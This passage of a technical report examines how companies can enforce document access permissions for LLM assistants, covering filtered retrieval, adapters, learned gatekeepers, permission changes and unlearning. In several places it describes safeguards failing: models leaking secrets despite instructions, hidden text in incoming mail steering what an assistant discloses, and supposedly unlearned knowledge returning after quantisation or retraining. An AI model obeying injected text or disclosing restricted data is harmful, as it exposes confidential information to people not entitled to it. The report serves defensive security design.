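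In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions on all inputs. They imagine an agent that runs some other program and takes a forbidden action only if that program finishes. A perfect checker for agents could therefore be used to determine whether any given program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible.

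This result covers all conceivable agents, including ones with unlimited memory. A real model accepts only a limited number of different requests, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are too many to test, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ requests of 100 tokens each. Software can't always predict how an agent will use a file the agent is allowed to read, but it doesn't have to if it never gives the agent the file. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents.

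### When the wording makes no difference

Suppose the company has kept the pay policy out of the model's training data and the assistant's notes, and software loads only documents that Ben may read. If $q$ is his question and $D_{Ben}$ is the set of those documents, the assistant's answer is

$$f(q, D_{Ben})$$

Ben controls $q$, but he can't use it to add anything to $D_{Ben}$. If the company changed the engineers' raise from 4% to 2% without changing his documents, the assistant would answer any question from Ben the same way as before, apart from its usual random variation. It might guess 4%, but it would be just as likely to do so if the real figure were 2%.

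Instructing a model to keep a figure secret does not guarantee that the figure stays secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that several leading commercial models could reveal a secret in their input through harmless-looking answers, despite instructions to protect it.

What a document says still matters when the company decides who may read it. If the company lets all staff read meeting minutes that mention the 4% raise, Ben can get the figure by asking directly.

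This kind of mistake is easier to manage than one made by a learned check on every request. The company labels the minutes once, before Ben asks anything, and someone can review the decision. If a classifier does the labelling, it may miss a document that says "remuneration uplift" instead of "pay rise", but Ben can't keep rewording the minutes until the classifier makes a mistake. The company can also restrict documents that the classifier is unsure about, though this sometimes hides harmless ones from people who need them.

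## What must be checked when a model reads documents for its users?

If software loads only documents that Ben may read, he can't get the pay policy by rewording his question. But while he waits, the software must find the useful passages among thousands or millions of files and leave out the forbidden ones.

### How retrieval finds a passage

Most retrieval systems search by meaning, so a question about a "raise" can find a file that only says "remuneration". Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual steps:

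1. Software cuts each document into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.
3. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
4. The software finds the $k$ passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
5. It puts those passages in the language model's input, along with the question.

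A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $d$:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the first number stand for money and the second for engineering, and suppose that "What raise will engineers get?" has the vector (4, 3):

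| Passage | Vector | Similarity | May Ben read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay policy, on engineers' raises | (3, 4) | 0.96 | No |
| Budget, on growth in salaries | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Design file, on engineering plans | (0, 1) | 0.60 | Yes |

The pay policy comes first whoever asks, because the formula includes nothing about the user. The software has to apply permissions separately.

### Before the search, after it or in the index

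If the software removes forbidden passages before the search, it correctly finds that the budget is the best match for Ben, but the search can be slow. Large collections usually have an index that links each vector to similar ones, so a search can follow the links to a good match without comparing the question with every passage. Removing the forbidden vectors can break those links. The software can instead compare the question with each permitted passage in turn. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that this is faster up to roughly 3,000 vectors, but it becomes slow for someone who is allowed to read a million.

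If the software filters after the search, it can use one shared index for everybody. But suppose it fetches only the best match, which is the pay policy. It then discards the policy and has nothing left for Ben, although the budget would have helped him. Nothing leaks as long as the software discards the passage before the language model reads it.

The third option is to build a separate index for each role. Searches are fast, and filtering doesn't cause them to miss documents, but the software has to store a copy of each document for every role that may read it. Separate indexes also give some protection against bugs. If a programmer forgets the filter on a shared index, Ben's search can return any document in it, whereas the index for his role contains only documents he may read.

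Some systems also follow links between records during retrieval. If the handbook links to the pay policy, the system must check Ben's access to both. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every link it follows.

### Why filtering afterwards is expensive

Suppose that Ben may read 5% of a large collection and the search returns ten documents. If his permissions have nothing to do with how well a document matches, the average number he may read is

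$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

So an average of 0.5 documents pass the permission check, and about 60% of the time none do ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). To keep ten on average, the software has to fetch 200, and even then it will keep fewer than ten almost half the time.

A figure of 5% is plausible. In the permission sets that Zhong and colleagues generated to test HoneyBee, the average user could read between 3.6% and 28.5% of the documents.

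The assumption about matching is less realistic, because people mostly ask about their own work and their files match those questions well. Filtering after the search is most likely to fail when the question is close to material the user is not allowed to read. Han and colleagues tested this with questions drawn from documents outside the user's permissions. The shared index found 90% to 93% of the documents it should have found, compared with at least 99% for their own methods.

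These failures are hard to notice because an assistant that finds nothing may tell Ben that the company has no information on the subject. Han and colleagues point out that in a hospital, missing a record that a doctor is allowed to read could change a treatment decision.

### HoneyBee

HoneyBee is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for every role. It starts with a single index and repeatedly splits the largest part that serves more than one role. At each step, it moves the role that reduces search time the most relative to the extra storage needed, and it stops when further moves don't help or the index reaches a storage limit. The software uses a table to look up which parts to search for each combination of roles. A part can still contain documents that some of its users aren't allowed to read, so the software filters the results where necessary.

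Zhong and colleagues tested this on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 made-up users and 100 roles. They compared it with filtering a shared index afterwards, and required both methods to find 95% of the right results. In the table, storage is relative to the shared index:

| How the permissions were generated | Share an average user may read | HoneyBee | Storage with an index per role | Storage with an index per combination of roles |
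| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company hierarchy | 3.6% | 6 times as fast, 1.4× storage | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| At random | 5.4% | 1.3 times as fast, 1.9× storage | 3.8× | 75× |
| By job function, up to 3 roles each | 12.8% | Over twice as fast, 3× storage | 7× | 134× |
| By job function, up to 9 roles each | 28.5% | Little to gain | 7× | 408× |

HoneyBee works best when permissions follow departments, because the documents then divide into groups with little overlap. It helps much less when permissions are random. An organisation where people mostly share files one at a time may be closer to the random case, so many companies would probably see less than the sixfold improvement. When people are allowed to read a large part of the collection, as in the last row, filtering after the search discards fewer results, so there is less reason to split the index.

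### Grouping documents by who may read them

Han and colleagues published a more detailed method, VEDA, in May 2026. It first groups together documents that exactly the same roles may read. If each employee of the made-up company has a separate role, the company's four documents form four groups, which match its security domains.

VEDA then improves this arrangement in two ways. It can copy the budget into the group that holds the pay policy, so that Ana has fewer places to search. The company then stores five documents instead of four, but Ana can read everything in the enlarged group, and Ben still uses the original copy of the budget. VEDA can also merge the two groups, which needs no extra storage. But Ben may read only half the documents in the merged group, so his search has to consider twice as many candidates.

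When someone asks a question, the software first searches the groups in which that person may read every document. It widens its search of a mixed group, where the person may read only some of the documents, only if that group might contain a better match than those already found.

Han and colleagues compared the methods on a million image vectors with 82 roles, on a laptop-class processor. EffVEDA is a version of VEDA that takes much less time to arrange the documents:

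| | Queries per second | Time per query, if run one at a time | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 24 | 41 ms | 1× |
| HoneyBee | 163 | 6 ms | 1.1× (target) |
| EffVEDA | 1,913 | 0.5 ms | 1.1× (target) |
| VEDA | 2,024 | 0.5 ms | 1.1× (target) |
| A separate index for each role | 5,766 | 0.2 ms | 11.4× |

VEDA is about 80 times as fast as filtering a shared index and needs only about 10% more storage. The comparison is slightly unfair to HoneyBee, since Zhong and colleagues reported its best results with at least 1.4 times the storage. Arranging the documents took HoneyBee about 78 minutes, VEDA 11 minutes and EffVEDA two seconds.

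A fast search can still be incomplete. ACORN-1, an earlier method that filters during the search, handled 2,118 queries per second on the same data, but it found less than 40% of what it should have in the test with questions from outside the user's permitted documents.

The difference between 41 milliseconds and half a millisecond hardly matters to one person chatting with an assistant, because the model takes much longer to write its answer. It matters more for a server with thousands of users, or for an assistant that runs dozens of searches per task. A shared index is still useful for people with broad access. When a user could read more than 80% of the collection, Han and colleagues sent the query to a shared index and filtered the results.

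### A language model as gatekeeper

All of these methods apply a fixed list of permissions. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to judge access from a written description of the user's role. The model judges the question before the search. The system then adds the user's role to the search query, and a separate model checks the answer against the retrieved text. Finally, the first model judges the answer.

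They tested the system on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard, for example, may ask only about wizards' spells. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall:

| | Accuracy | F1 | Forbidden questions allowed | Permitted questions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARBITER with Qwen2.5 14B | 85% | 0.89 | About 23 | About 35 |
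| Fixed role rules with the same model | 91% | 0.93 | About 5 | About 32 |

ARBITER let through more than four times as many forbidden questions, although the accuracy figures look close. It did worse with the other three models, with accuracy between 75% and 82%.

The test probably makes the fixed rules look worse than they would in a company. Comparing a role with a list is exact, so the mistakes came from the search, which sometimes missed the right document, and from the model, which sometimes answered from what it had learned about the game in pretraining. In one example, a paladin asked about a spell that paladins can't use, and the model described it from memory. It couldn't do this with a pay policy it had never seen.

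Lorenzo and colleagues present the method as a supplement to role-based access control and say it isn't yet ready for deployment. That role seems right for it. The fixed rules could decide which documents to load, and the language model could then check the answer for anything the rules missed. Because the model could only remove information, its mistakes wouldn't give anyone extra access.

### When Ana writes to Ben

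So far, the person who asked the question has also been the one who read the answer. Now suppose Ben emails Ana about next year's plans and Ana asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches with Ana's permissions, finds the pay policy and writes that engineers will get 4%. Ana was allowed to see everything the assistant read, but Ben will read the reply.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore want the software to check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any document, much like their rule for training data. If $P$ is the set of people in the conversation and $acc(u)$ is the set of documents that user $u$ may read, the assistant may use only

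$$D_P = \bigcap_{u \in P} acc(u)$$

which means the documents that all of them may read. For Ana's email, the permitted set shrinks as she adds recipients:

| People in the conversation | Documents the assistant may use |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | Pay policy, budget, handbook |
| Ana and Ben | Budget, handbook |
| Ana, Ben and Chao | Handbook |
| Ana, Ben, Chao and an outside supplier | None |

Adding a person can never enlarge the set of documents that everyone in a group can read. If each of five people could read half of 1,000 documents, and their permissions were unrelated, only about 31 documents would be open to all five ($1{,}000 \times 0.5^5$). Colleagues on the same team usually have similar permissions, so the set should shrink more slowly for them. The recipients of a large mailing list will often share access only to files open to all staff.

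The rule also covers people copied into an email and everyone who can read a jointly written document. If Ana adds Chao after the assistant has finished the draft, the software should repeat the check, because the draft may contain a figure from the budget. The check can't cover people to whom Ben later forwards the email.

Text hidden in an incoming message can steer what an assistant fetches and discloses, which is another reason to check the sender's permissions before the model reads anything.

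### What consent can and can't do

Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception. If Ana reviews email drafts before sending them, the assistant may use a document that Ben can't read, as long as she explicitly agrees. If the assistant sends emails by itself, the software must leave the document out.

The exception is useful because some replies need restricted information. Suppose Ben asks whether he can tell an engineer to expect 3%. With only the budget and the handbook, the assistant might well wrongly say yes. Ana may prefer to let the assistant read the pay policy and then edit the reply herself.

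Ana could easily approve a draft that says "I'd hold off on telling her 3%, she may be pleasantly surprised" without noticing how much it gives away, so approving a draft shouldn't count as agreeing to share the document behind it. Before the model sees the document's text, the software should name the document and the people who can't read it, and ask Ana whether to use it.

Ana's agreement may also not be enough. Bhatt and colleagues discuss information in Alice's own mailbox and files, which they treat as hers to control. The pay policy's ACL allows Ana to read it but doesn't give her permission to pass it on. For files like this, requiring consent from the document's owner would be safer.

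### Files that too many people can open

Every method based on access lists depends on the lists being right. Suppose someone once shared the pay policy with "all staff" to get quick comments on a draft, and nobody changed the setting back. Ben has been able to open the file ever since, but he didn't know it existed. Once the company installs an assistant, he can learn what the file says just by asking about pay.

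This is a known problem with Microsoft's Copilot, which searches a company's files and emails for its staff. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report with a headline about customers discovering that Copilot could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

Two years later, a video about an employee who learns from Copilot that she will lose her job went viral. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reported for Fortune that the video was a joke, but security experts told him that the risk was real. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but the experts worry about how much that includes. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* lists old sharing settings, public links and groups with excessive permissions as the usual reasons employees can see too much.

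Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, said that his firm had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He didn't name any companies in the published remarks, and his firm sells protection against such leaks, so his statement is weak evidence of how common they are. But his explanation is convincing. Companies have relied on people giving up when information is hard to find, and agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

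Concern about leaks affects what companies do, however many leaks there actually are. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a CoreView survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data.

Bargury recommends detecting and responding to exposures quickly, because he thinks trying to keep all sensitive data out of an agent's reach will fail. Detection can help a company find files with the wrong permissions, but it can't make Ben forget the 4% figure. It would be better to correct the permissions on the most sensitive files before turning the assistant on. For example, the company could search for files about pay or redundancies that large groups can open.

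### A bug in a second safeguard

Companies can also label documents as confidential and set Copilot not to use them, even when the user has permission to read them. This gives some protection when an access list is wrong. But in January 2026, a bug made Copilot Chat ignore these labels on emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders.

Microsoft told the technology site ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The users had written the emails themselves. Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, adds that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February but didn't say how many organisations the bug had affected.

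The incident shows that ordinary software can also fail to enforce a rule. Unlike with a learned check, engineers could trace this failure to an error in the code and fix it for every customer.

### Mixed documents and combined facts

Correct lists don't help if a single document contains both open and restricted information. The minutes that mention the 4% raise might also have ten harmless pages, which Ben couldn't read if the company restricted the whole file.

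Retrieval already cuts documents into passages, so the company could give each passage its own access list. But someone would have to decide where the restricted part of each document begins and ends, which is a lot of work for a large archive. It's probably more realistic to keep pay decisions in a separate file from now on and restrict the old minutes that matter most.

Permitted documents can also reveal a restricted fact when combined. For example, Ben can work out the engineers' raise from the budget and the handbook. The all-participants rule doesn't prevent this, because he is allowed to read both.

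Research on this problem is thin. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 defences for retrieval systems and found only two that limit what someone can recover by asking many questions. One of them, SEAL-Tag, tracks the evidence used across a series of questions to limit what the answers reveal together. A company could use something similar to stop its assistant from completing the calculation, but Ben could still open the two files and do the sum himself.

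## What has to be updated when a permission changes?

So far, the made-up company's table of permissions has stayed the same. In a real company, it would change often as people join, leave and move between departments. When authorisation is non-static like this, the right answer depends on when someone asks as well as who asks.

The work needed to change a permission depends mostly on where the method stores it. Someone can edit a line in a file in seconds, but changing a permission trained into a model's weights may take another training run.

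### Five kinds of change

For these examples, the company has added the travel policy, which everyone may read and which is in the same security domain as the handbook.

| Change | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A user gains a permission | Chao starts to help with the budget |
| A user loses a permission | Ben leaves the design project |
| The company reclassifies a document | Only Ana may read the travel policy from now on |
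| The company must delete a document | The contractor who wrote the design file withdraws the right to use it |
| A new category appears | The company plans a merger and creates a label for the files |

If the company is slow to record that Chao may read the budget, Chao gets a less helpful answer for a while. If it's slow to record that Ben has lost the design file, Ben may learn something he shouldn't. A system that was safe for a user stays safe when that user's permissions grow, but may become unsafe when they shrink. The company can therefore leave gains until the evening, but it should apply losses at once. (Reclassification can go either way. If the company opened the pay policy to everyone, a delay would do no harm.)

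Deletion is harder because nobody may use the document afterwards, including people who were previously allowed to read it. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) lists data protection requests, copyright claims and missing licences as reasons why an organisation might suddenly lose the right to use some of its data. Its example is The Stack, a large public collection of source code. Programmers can have their code left out of future versions, but this does not change models already trained on earlier ones.

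### When a permission changes halfway through a task

Ordinary access control checks permission once, when someone opens a file. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed that a system should be able to check again while the person is using the file, and withdraw access if the check fails. They called this usage control.

This matters when an assistant works on a long task. Suppose that at 2:00 Ben asks it to compare the budget with the costs in the design file, which takes twenty minutes and dozens of searches. At 2:10, the company takes him off the design project. If the software checked his permissions only at the start, he still gets the full comparison at 2:20. Under usage control, the subset rule has to hold at every step:

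$$C_{req}(k) \subseteq C_u(t_k)$$

Here $C_{req}(k)$ is the set of permissions that step $k$ requires, and $C_u(t_k)$ is the set that Ben has when that step happens. Showing him the answer is also a step, and it requires permission for everything the assistant has read in earlier steps.

By 2:10, passages from the design file are already in the model's input. The software could tell the model to ignore them, but that would be learned enforcement. It is safer to discard the unfinished work and start again with the documents Ben may still read. The company loses ten minutes of computing, which seems a reasonable price for something that should happen rarely. (Saved conversations and notes raise the same problem over months instead of minutes.)

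### New text and an old list

Checking often doesn't help if the list is out of date. Large services keep copies of their access lists in many places to make checks fast, and the copies take time to catch up. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that Google built to check permissions for products such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. One danger it addresses is what they call the "new enemy" problem. At the made-up company, it could happen like this:

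1. At 9:00, the company removes Ben from the design file's ACL.
2. At 9:05, Chao adds the launch price to the file.
3. At 9:06, Ben asks what the launch price is. The software finds the new text but checks it against a copy of the ACL from 8:55, which still lists him.

Ben could have read the old version of the file until 9:00, so showing it to him for a few more minutes does little damage. But he never had permission to see the launch price. Zanzibar prevents this by issuing a token for each new version of a document, which records the time of the change. When someone asks for that version, the system uses only a list that is at least as recent:

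$$t_{list} \ge t_{text}$$

The text is from 9:05, so the software can't use the permission list from 8:55. It can still use slightly old lists for documents that haven't changed, so most checks stay fast. Pang and colleagues reported that 95% of checks took less than 10 milliseconds.

Retrieval systems are prone to the same problem, because a search index often has its own copies of the text and the permissions, which may update at different times. The software can avoid this by recording when each passage last changed, or by checking the original ACL just before giving a passage to the model.

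With that precaution, retrieval can handle all five changes without any retraining of the language model. The company edits the ACL when a user gains or loses a permission, or when it reclassifies a document. To delete a document, it deletes the file and removes its passages from the index. For a new category, it adds a label. Separate indexes for each role need a little more work. When the company restricts the travel policy to Ana, the software has to delete the copies in the indexes that Ben and Chao use.

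### Losing a whole model over one document

Suppose the company trained one shared model on the budget and the handbook for Ana and Ben, and another on the handbook and the design file for Ben and Chao. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, a user may use a model only if they are allowed to read every document it learned from, so the software has to check the current access lists at every request. The researchers acknowledge that these lists change and that the system must stay secure when they do, but they leave the problem for future work.

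When Ben loses permission to read the design file, he must also lose access to the model trained on it, even though he may still read the handbook. The company can cut him off immediately because ordinary software controls who may use each model. If it wants him to keep using the model, it has to retrain the model on the handbook alone, and then Chao gets no help with the design file.

Losing a model hurts more when it has learned from many files. Say that a model learned from 10,000 files, and that Ben has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing any particular file in a given month. If the losses are independent, the chance that he may still use the model at the end of the month is

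$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

In practice, people tend to lose access to whole folders at once, so Ben would probably keep access to the model for longer than this suggests. But a company that trains on many folders should expect users to lose access to the model steadily.

New access is easy to grant. If Chao gains access to the budget, the company can immediately let Chao use the model trained on the budget and the handbook. Reclassifying the travel policy is harder if both models were trained on it along with the handbook, because neither Ben nor Chao may then use either model until the company retrains it. If the company has to delete a document, it must discard or retrain every model trained on that document, regardless of who uses the model. A merger plan can't leak from models that weren't trained on it, so the company needs to retrain a model only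 if it wants the model to learn the plan.

Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's version of this approach, trains on a snapshot of the files. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the snapshot doesn't change when the originals do, and the company's retention policies for the originals don't apply to it. So deleting the design file from the company's file server wouldn't remove it from the snapshot or the model. An administrator can block a tuned assistant immediately, and deleting the assistant also deletes its model and snapshot.

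The guide is inconsistent about what happens if an administrator turns off tuning for the whole organisation. One passage states nobody can then use the tuned assistants, while two others state the assistants keep working. In an emergency, it would be better to block the individual assistant.

Customers can also lose the ability to retrain a tuned assistant while it still exists. The Microsoft notice that itelio reposted describes a pause in tuning. During that pause, a customer who had to remove a document could block or delete the assistant but couldn't retrain it.

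### Editing the map of adapters

Some of these changes take much less work with adapters because the software has a map of which adapters to load for each user. Under Activate, which has one adapter per security domain, the software stops loading the design file's adapter for Ben but still loads his other two.

Union does worse here, although it gave the best answers in Jayaraman and colleagues' tests. Ben's adapter under Union was trained on the budget, the handbook and the design file together, so he can't use it any more. He now needs one trained on just the budget and the handbook, which doesn't exist because nobody at the company has had that combination before. He can't use Ana's, which was trained on the pay policy, or Chao's, which was trained on the design file. Until the company trains one for him, Ben has only the base model.

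If Chao gains access to the budget while Ben still has all his permissions, they are allowed to read the same documents, and the map can send Chao to Ben's adapter. If Ana gains access to the design file, she needs a new adapter because she is the first person with access to everything, but she can safely use her old one in the meantime. Under Merge, the company can combine existing adapters for a new group of permissions without training anything.

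The map is less useful when the company reclassifies one document out of many. Under Activate and Merge, the travel policy shares an adapter with the handbook, so the company has to retrain that adapter without the policy. Under Merge, it must then rebuild every merged adapter that used the old one. Under Union, all three employees' adapters were trained on the travel policy. Ana may keep hers, but the company has to retrain Ben's and Chao's. If it had to delete the policy, it would have to retrain all three.

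A new category needs a new adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that the organisation knows its domains, and the combinations it will need for merging, before training starts. Nothing in the design seems to prevent the organisation from adding an adapter later, but they don't test this.

### AdapterSwap

Fleshman and colleagues designed AdapterSwap for data that keeps changing. It works as follows:

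1. The company divides its documents by access category. It then splits large categories into smaller groups, depending on how much computing it is willing to spend on training each adapter.
2. It trains one adapter on each group and leaves the base model unchanged.
3. It fits a selector, which learns what kind of text each group contains.
4. When someone asks a question, the selector ranks the adapters by how well the question fits each group. The software excludes any that the user isn't allowed to use and loads the best of the rest. It can also combine the best two or three.
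5. To remove a document, the company takes it out of its group, discards that group's adapter and trains a new one on the remaining documents.

The selector turns text into a list of 768 numbers and shortens the list in the way that best separates the groups. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model with one cluster for each adapter.

Removal works because no part of the new system has learned from the document, assuming the base model never saw it. The company ends up with the same kind of system it would have had without the document. The company may also have to refit the selector if the document was among the samples used to fit it, but this is quick.

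When a user gains or loses a permission, only the filter in step 4 has to change. Reclassifying the travel policy means retraining the adapters for the group it leaves and the group it joins. Adding a category requires training a new adapter and refitting the selector.

### How well AdapterSwap worked

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on about a million pages from 21 websites, treating each website as an access category. They gave a model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half (lower is better). They used four open models with about 7 billion parameters each:

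| | User may use every adapter | User may not use the right adapter | Right adapter, before removing the page | Same group's adapter, after removal and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

In the first two columns, the selector chose the adapter. In the last two, the researchers loaded the adapter for the page's own website.

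Restricting an adapter and removing a page both made the text much harder to predict. At a perplexity of 1.4, the model has nearly memorized the page, so a mistake in the filter would expose much of it.

Perplexity was lower after a removal than without access to the website's adapter. This is probably because the retrained adapter was still trained on the website's other pages, which have a similar style and may repeat some of the same facts. Similarly, if the made-up company deleted the pay policy but kept minutes in the same group that mention the 4% raise, the new adapter could still learn the figure. The guarantee covers only the deleted document, so the company itself has to find every other copy of the information.

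The selector ranked the right adapter first between 69% and 81% of the time. When the software combined the top two adapters, perplexity rose to 14.4 for Falcon, 19.5 for Llama 2, 34.8 for Mistral and 588 for Gemma. These results are about as bad as having no access to the right adapter, though Fleshman and colleagues call all but Gemma's reasonable. Combining adapters would therefore be a poor choice when Ben asks a question that needs both the budget and the design file. The researchers didn't test such questions, because each page belonged to only one group.

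They also simulated the arrival of new data with a year of news articles, using Falcon and one adapter per month. A single adapter that they kept training on new months quickly got worse at predicting the first month's articles. Retraining on everything each month reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. AdapterSwap couldn't get worse in this test because the researchers always loaded the first month's adapter, which never changed. Letting the selector choose among the months would have been more informative.

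### What a removal costs

Retraining one adapter was up to 80 times as efficient as fine-tuning on the whole dataset. (Fleshman and colleagues put an adapter at under 0.1% of the base model's parameters. With the settings they list for this experiment, it should be closer to 2% for Llama 2, but that is still small.)

Smaller groups make each removal cheaper, and the total training time for all the adapters stays roughly the same. However, the savings shrink if the company has to remove many documents at once. Suppose it has 80 adapters of equal size and must delete 100 documents scattered at random. The number of adapters it can expect to retrain is

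$$80 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{79}{80}\right)^{100}\right) \approx 57$$

So the company would redo more than two-thirds of the training. If all 100 documents came from the same contractor and the company had put them in one group, it would retrain only one adapter. A company forming its groups should therefore consider which documents it may have to delete together, as well as who may read them.

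### Unlearning

Retraining is still slow for a model that learned everything in one set of weights. Unlearning methods try to remove a document's influence by adjusting the finished model instead. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training documents, $d$ the document to remove and $U$ the removal procedure. Removal is exact if, for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), d) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus \{d\}) \in S]$$

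Under this standard, the company is just as likely to end up with any given model as if it had trained without the document. AdapterSwap meets the standard for the affected adapter because it removes a document by training the adapter again without it. Approximate unlearning methods mostly train the model until it stops producing the content. This takes less computation than retraining, but the company can't confirm that the knowledge is gone by asking the model questions, since the model may only have learned not to state it. Fleshman and colleagues similarly note that none of the methods for knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model's weights, can guarantee the complete removal of a training example.

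The hidden knowledge can come back by accident. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models after unlearning and again after quantisation, which is commonly used to make models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely. Models that had been through unlearning methods that try to preserve general abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight. The researchers' explanation is that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid the change. A company could therefore remove the design file, test the model, then compress it to save money and unknowingly restore most of what it had removed.

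Further training can have a similar effect. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other targeted facts, which they couldn't have inferred from the retraining facts. All of these facts came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suggest that unlearning may look more robust for facts learned in fine-tuning, so the figure for a company's own documents could be lower.

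Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong tool when Ben leaves the design project. It would remove the design file from the shared model for everyone, including Chao, who still needs it. Unlearning makes more sense for deletions, and mainly when retraining isn't feasible, as it usually isn't for knowledge from pretraining.

### A key that everyone shares

SudoLM unlocks restricted knowledge with one secret key, which the model learns in training. The company can easily give someone access by sharing the key, but it can't withdraw the key from one holder. If Ben has it, he can keep using it until the company retrains the model with a new key and gives that key to everyone else. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key as a limitation where credentials need frequent updates.

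If the company's software adds the key after login, it only has to stop adding the key to Ben's requests to withdraw his access. But then ordinary software handles the permission changes, and the key is just a fixed switch inside the system.

Training also determines which questions the key protects. If the company restricts the travel policy or creates a merger category, it has to retrain the model. To delete a document, the company has to go back to a model that was never trained on that document.

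### New labels for Chain-of-Authorization

Chain-of-Authorization handles a gained or lost permission well. The software puts the user's labels in the system prompt at every request, so it can leave out Ben's design label from the next request onwards. The labels on retrieved documents and tools are also in the input, so the company can change them just as quickly.

With knowledge in the weights, though, the model has to work out the label from the question. Suppose the travel policy had the same label as the handbook during training, and the company now gives it the pay policy's label. When Ben asks about hotel limits, the model is likely to write that the question is about the handbook, find that he has permission and answer. The company would have to retrain the model to correct this. If it wanted to restrict everything under a label, it could take the label away from users instead, but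 here Ben and Chao would also lose access to the handbook.

Adding a new category is harder still. Li and colleagues give each permission label its own new token in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns the token's meaning during training. A "merger" label created later would be an untrained token. The model might refuse everyone, or it might match the label correctly because it only has to compare two identical tokens. Li and colleagues don't test new or redefined labels, so we don't know which would happen.

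The paper credits the method with reliably handling "non-static authorization boundaries", based on a test with reworded requests in which the user's label varied between prompts. The test shows that the model uses the label in each prompt, which is necessary for handling change. But the labels and what each one covered stayed the same throughout. No policy changed after training, and no user gained or lost a permission during a conversation.

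A better test would let Ben ask about the design file, then withdraw his label and let him ask again with the first answer still in the model's input. Another would move some documents to a different label after training and count how often the model still used the old one.

### What each change costs

Written rules are as easy to change as the labels in a prompt. Steering is harder to update. The software can switch to another user's settings at once, but a new permission needs new anchors or, for *Permit*, another training run. Neither written rules nor steering removes a document from the weights.

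If organisations mostly deal with people moving between stable roles, as HoneyBee says, the work needed when a user loses a permission matters most from day to day. Retrieval, Activate and AdapterSwap all handle this well. Deletions should be less common, but a company may be legally required to delete a document, and then it needs to know exactly which models learned from it. The company should keep a record of this from the first training run, because it can't reliably reconstruct one from the weights later.

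In the table, "reclassified" means that fewer people may read the document than before:

| | User gains a permission | User loses a permission | Document reclassified | Document deleted | New category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Edit the list | Edit the list | Edit the list | Delete the file and its copies in the index | Add a label |
| Shared model | Open any model the user now qualifies for | Close the model to the user, or retrain it | Close the model to those affected, or retrain it | Retrain every model that learned it | Retrain to include it |
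| Activate | Edit the map | Edit the map | Retrain the adapter it leaves and the one it joins | Retrain one adapter | Train one adapter |
| Union | Edit the map, or train an adapter for a new combination | Edit the map, or train an adapter for a new combination | Retrain the adapters of those who lose it | Retrain every adapter that learned it | Train an adapter for each new combination |
| AdapterSwap | Edit the filter | Edit the filter | Retrain the adapter it leaves and the one it joins | Retrain one adapter | Train one adapter and refit the selector |
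| SudoLM | Share the key | Retrain with a new key, unless software holds the key | Retrain | Retrain from a model that never learned it | Retrain, with only two levels of access |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Edit the prompt | Edit the prompt | Edit the label on a supplied document, retrain for knowledge in the weights | Retrain from a model that never learned it | Probably retrain (untested) |

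## What happens to memories made before a permission was withdrawn?

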